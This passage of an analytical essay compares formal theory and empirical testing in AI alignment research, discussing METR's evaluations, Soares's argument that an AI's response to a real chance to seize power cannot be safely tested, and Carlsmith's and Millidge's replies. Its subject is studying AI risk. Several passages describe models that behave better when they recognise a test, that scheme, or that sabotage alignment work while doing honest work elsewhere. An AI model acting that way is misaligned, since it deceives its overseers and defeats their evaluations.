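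Test results also go out of date, and testers have to repeat their work for each new model. When METR (2026) replaced its tasks in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Outsiders can't rerun those models to check the results, but anyone can still check the debate theorem of 2018.

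### Whether the warning comes from outside

Aaronson wanted researchers to have an external check that could show when they were wrong. A test doesn't always provide one. The designers of the nine image defences had attacked their own work and found little wrong with it. In alignment tests, a language model often does the grading, and the model being tested, unlike an image classifier or a theorem, may behave better because it has recognised the test.

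A formal proof gives a very independent signal because Lean applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. So the Alignment Research Center's staff could accept an AI system's refutation of their conjecture without trusting the system. Christiano's stories about how AI could fail are at the other extreme, because the same person invents a story and judges whether it is plausible. Formal theory therefore does at least as well as testing on independence, and informal theory does much worse.

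Independence also depends on who controls access. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. That doesn't make the summary wrong, but outsiders often need a company's permission to test its newest model, and they don't need permission to check a published proof.

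### How far a claim reaches

Theory has the advantage in covering untested cases. A certificate for an image covers every change within the radius, including those no attacker has thought of, and the power-seeking theorem covers agents that nobody has built. A clean red-teaming record covers only the attacks people tried, and extending it to other attacks requires an assumption about them.

Theorists, in turn, have to rely on premises. Buhl and colleagues' safety case for debate has nine, and the team does not yet have good evidence for two. If each premise had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all nine were true would be 0.95⁹, or about 63%. The conclusion might still be true if a premise failed, so its probability would be at least 63%, but that is far from the certainty people associate with a proof.

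Image certificates have much less of this problem because the defenders generate the random noise that the theorem describes. A theorem is therefore most useful when engineers can build a system that satisfies its premises, and less useful when the premises describe human judgement or the goals a model happened to learn in training.

### The distance between what is checked and what is wanted

Both methods rely on proxies. Naam thinks that automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. Theorists use the ability to achieve many goals as a proxy for dangerous power, and a small ℓ2 distance between two pictures as a proxy for their looking the same.

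Theory often studies something further from the real concern than testing does, but the main difference is that testers have been able to measure the distance. They have done so between virology scores and laboratory work, and between agents' behaviour in a test and in real use. Thorstad's Dreamland gives a reason to doubt one definition of power, but doesn't measure how far that definition is from the kind of power people fear. Theorists could measure something comparable for debate, because people could hold debates and see what went wrong.

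Testing has this advantage only where researchers can eventually observe the outcome that matters. They can watch novices in a laboratory and count a model's failures in ordinary use, but they can't give an AI system a real chance to take over the world and then use the result to improve the test.

### An opportunity nobody can safely test

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues from this limit in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He considers an AI that can do scientific research on its own and could use that ability to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If testers give such a system a real opportunity to seize power, a bad result is the catastrophe they wanted to prevent. If the opportunity isn't real, the system may behave well because of some difference between the test and reality.

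Soares compares testing an AI before it has real power to choosing a dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. He may behave well while the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, but that reveals little about what he would do with an army. Researchers could build a simulation that seems real to an AI, but they would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know that the simulation had put it in the same state of mind as real power would. Soares concludes that for some parts of a system's design, people will have to rely on a theory that works on the first high-stakes attempt.

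The dilemma seems sound. It is close to the theorem that no behavioural test can distinguish two policies that differ only outside the test. However, the theory Soares wants is a science of artificial minds, not mainly a collection of theorems. He says researchers could show they had such a science by writing small programs by hand that do part of what trained networks do, or by predicting strange failures in advance. He calls research on the inside of current models an important foundation. His argument therefore supports explaining how AI systems work, which takes experiments as well as mathematics.

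His other main example, Newton's mechanics, is as much a warning about theory as about testing. It made excellent predictions for centuries, with only small anomalies such as a slight error in Mercury's predicted orbit, but it fails near the speed of light. Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by about one part in three billion for a satellite in low orbit, but is 13% too low at half the speed of light. An alignment theory could have an equally good record on weak systems and still fail on the first strong one.

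Soares accepts this. He thinks researchers are nowhere near a theory that even predicts laboratory results, and he recommends stopping and looking for another route, such as copying human minds into computers. If people do use a powerful AI, he suggests giving it the smallest task that would be enough, just as Newton's laws are good enough for putting a satellite in orbit.

A commenter on the essay objects that engineers have solved problems of control by experiment. The commenter says the Wright brothers found that much of the published theory of flight was wrong, collected their own data, and learned to steer once their gliders flew well enough. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks theory has to come first, but it doesn't address the problem of the first high-stakes attempt, because the Wrights could crash a glider and build another.

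### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith does not find the usual arguments against experimental methods decisive. Much of his case for automating alignment research is also relevant to the argument from the first attempt, though he addresses a somewhat different problem.

He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether people alone can work out how to build a safe superintelligence. They could first build an AI that is as good at alignment research as the best human experts, then use it to help with the rest. If people can align a superintelligence, they should also be able to align this weaker system. His proposal makes the first step smaller, and so closer to systems researchers have already studied. But it doesn't remove the high-stakes attempt. Researchers would still have to trust a system with expert-level abilities, and Soares expects such systems to speed up the development of more powerful AI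 long before they help much with alignment.

Carlsmith argues that even if people can't check all of an AI's research, they can study how its behaviour carries over from tasks they check well to tasks they check badly. He thinks this could be extremely powerful, even without much ability to look inside the system, provided that the AI isn't scheming. He is probably right, because an AI that makes honest mistakes has no reason to save them for the cases nobody can check. But the argument doesn't cover scheming, which is the danger Soares worries about most.

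The record of past models can only partly fill this gap. Suppose a safety method has carried over from one generation of models to the next ten times in a row. Even if those ten steps were independent trials with the same chance of failure, the 95% upper bound on that chance would be about 26%. Running millions more prompts wouldn't lower this bound, because each new generation counts as only one trial. Soares would add that the step to a system that can seize power is unlike the earlier ones.

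People could also use AI to help them evaluate AI research, as in debate. Carlsmith leaves open how far this approach can go, but he doubts it would enable ordinary crowdworkers to judge new work in string theory. The reply is most convincing when AI helps experts find mistakes they would recognise once they saw them.

He puts more weight on how much work automated researchers could do. They could run a vast number of experiments on oversight, how behaviour generalises and how to detect scheming. The AI agents that reduced ten known failures in small models show that part of this is already possible. Whether this work answers Soares depends on what the experiments produce. More behavioural tests of the same kind wouldn't be enough, but better tools for looking inside a model might help.

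Carlsmith also takes some comfort in other fields having the same problem. Companies that want AI to do biology or physics need to know whether its research is any good, so they have a commercial reason to solve the problem. This is the weakest reply, largely for reasons he gives himself. Mistakes in other fields may matter less, and the solutions may arrive too late for alignment. A scheming AI might also do honest work in biology while sabotaging work on alignment, in which case its success in biology would be a poor guide to its work on alignment.

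He lists three possibilities for scheming: it might not arise by default, it might arise but researchers might detect or prevent it, or they might get good research even from a scheming AI, which he calls scary. The second is a promising subject for experiments, since researchers can deliberately train schemers and try to catch them. The first is a claim about what training produces, and extending it to much stronger systems requires at least a modest theory of training.

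Carlsmith shows that experiments could contribute much more than Soares allows, but not that they would be enough on their own. At some point someone has to decide, without a test that can settle the question, that the remaining differences between the last test and the real opportunity don't matter.

### Theory without data

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same difficulty. Because people can't safely spend decades experimenting on a superhuman AI, he wants researchers to find inventive ways to get evidence from weaker systems, including by deliberately creating deception in models too weak to be dangerous. He thinks theory rarely makes progress without a steady supply of new evidence.

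One of his reasons is that each step of an argument allows many possible next steps, so the number of possible arguments grows exponentially with length and nobody can search them all. Another is that mistakes accumulate. Suppose each step in an informal argument has a 95% chance of being right. A 20-step argument then has only a 36% chance of containing no mistakes. If an experiment could reveal any mistake after every five steps, researchers could redo those five steps before going on. They would finish with no mistakes after about 26 steps on average, including the repeats.

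Without such checks, Millidge expects a field to divide into schools. Many theories fit the little evidence there is, so people gather around a founder's arguments and fill in the details. The debates may excite the participants, but decades later little has changed. He cites astronomy before telescopes as an example and worries that alignment research may be going the same way. Aaronson had a similar fear about a field without feedback.

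Millidge also points out that practice has usually come before theory. Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine in 1712 and James Watt greatly improved it in 1764, but a theory of why such engines work only began to emerge in the early nineteenth century. He admits that a delay of 50 years would probably be fatal for alignment. The developers of radio and nuclear weapons, by contrast, already had most of the theory, though the theory behind radio had grown out of decades of experiments with electricity.

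This argument is stronger against informal reasoning than against mathematics. A proof checker also catches mistakes along the way, and it needs no data about the world. Theorists of quantum computing made progress for years before anyone had a large machine to test. Millidge lists programming language theory as a stagnant field, although it helped produce proof checkers like Lean. But his case for evidence is convincing when the problem is a definition that fits the world badly, because a checker can't detect that.

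Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed one way to get such evidence in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers would choose a model that knows more about a subject than the non-experts training it, but less than the best experts. The non-experts would try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the experts would then check the results. She called this "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. The experts' check provides the independent signal that is missing when nobody knows the right answer.

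The method needs experts who know more than the model, and such experts are becoming scarce in some subjects. Models already outscore virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Researchers can still use weaker models, or problems whose answers they learn later, but the results have to carry over to stronger models and to problems without known answers.

Millidge accepts that theory provides the generality needed for systems nobody has built yet. If studying weaker models turns out to reveal nothing about stronger ones, and people can't contain a superhuman AI long enough to study it, he sees little choice but to work out a general theory and use it once, though he isn't optimistic about that. He and Soares largely agree about what would follow if experience with weak systems didn't carry over, but disagree about how likely that is. Researchers can test whether it carries over each time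 a stronger model appears, except at the most important step, the one to superhuman AI.

### Checkable and uncheckable work

The four comparisons suggest another reading, in which the important division is between work that people can check and work that they can't. A score on a coding task and a proof in Lean would then belong together, because people agree on how to check each one. Choosing what to test and choosing what to define would also belong together, because people have no agreed way to check whether those choices are right. Carlsmith's categories fit this reading. He counts mathematics as normal science, and he is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods.

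If checking is what matters, AI systems should automate proofs about as readily as code, and be worse at choosing definitions and questions. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with automatic checks, which Newsroom America notes has driven gains in both coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. If the real division were between experiment and theory, proofs should lag behind code.

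Proofs have kept pace with testing, and an AI system can now produce them in large quantities. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, many with machine-checked proofs. The number of manuscripts doesn't measure the model's success rate or the importance of the results.

A month later, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the report is correct, confidence in the result depends mostly on Lean and on whether the statement proved in Lean is really the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had agreed on how to state the hypothesis long before Claude existed, but nobody has a comparable statement for "this AI is aligned".

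METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's September tests of Claude Opus 5.5 had already included a set of conceptual arguments rated by people and a contest to train a small language model quickly, so METR was testing models on both kinds of work.

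The reported results for evaluation design are hard to reconcile. According to Newsroom America, which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff didn't consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The same article says that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if METR's bar is lower than usefulness, or if a design can be competent without being one that METR needs. The article doesn't say which explanation is right or how many designs there were. If there were only 20, finding none useful would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

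On either account, models were much less impressive at designing evaluations than at writing proofs. If they went from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year, as on one account, the lag may be short, but if they still produce nothing useful, as on the other, the improvement in METR's ratings may not matter much in practice.

Political science provides similar evidence. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This is a finer division than the one between theory and experiment, because designing a study also takes judgement. There are well-known standards for a good design once the question is fixed, but far fewer for a good question.

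But Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses of "experimental research taste". According to these analyses, AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. If they do measure research taste, the lag in judgement may already have disappeared for some kinds of experiment.

Whether people can check a kind of work does not by itself predict how well AI will do it. In OpenAI's records of its own research, its agents did much worse at writing code for the systems that run its models than at monitoring training runs. If checking were all that mattered, code should be one of the easier kinds of work, since a computer can run and test it. The coding tasks may have been harder, or automatic tests may capture only part of what engineers want from this code.

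### What the evidence leaves undecided

Unlike a simple division between testing and theory, the rival reading explains why proofs and code have advanced together and why choosing a good test resembles choosing a good definition. But the evidence from AI systems is indirect, because it shows which work is easy to automate, and that may not be the work in which people can best correct their own mistakes. Carlsmith suggests that alignment research may also lag because the field is young and has few good examples or experts to learn from. In that case, more examples could improve the models' work even if checking it remained as hard as before.

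A higher score on METR's judgement tasks would also be hard to interpret. When people rate arguments or evaluations, a model can do well by predicting their ratings. If the raters share a mistake, a model that agrees with them will score better than one that is right. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

OpenAI's staff spent 77% more documented workweeks on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January. OpenAI attributes the increase to new hires and to researchers moving from other areas, and says that it accelerated after the company's response to the Hugging Face incident in July. The increase is therefore weak evidence that AI can't yet do much of this work.

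For alignment theory, the main uncertainty is whether writing definitions resembles METR's tasks at all. Writing definitions is like designing an evaluation, since both involve turning a vague concern into something precise, and like scoring philosophical arguments, since there is no agreed way to check the answer in either case.

But trying to prove theorems with a definition can also reveal its flaws. Specialists found the faulty definition of stability in the debate paper because the proof depended on it. Turner and colleagues could see that their definition of power gave an odd answer about winning lottery tickets. An AI system that is good at proofs could test thousands of candidate definitions this way, discarding those that lead to contradictions or absurd results. AI could then speed up this part of theory more than METR's results suggest, provided most bad definitions fail such tests.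 If many pass but still don't capture what people want, most of the theorems the AI proves would be valid but based on the wrong definitions.

Researchers could study this directly by giving both models and people Aaronson's open problem of defining an unremovable backdoor. Specialists who didn't know which proposals came from people could then try to find a case that each definition gets wrong. Counting these cases and timing how long each took to find would measure feedback on definitions the way red teaming measures feedback on filters.
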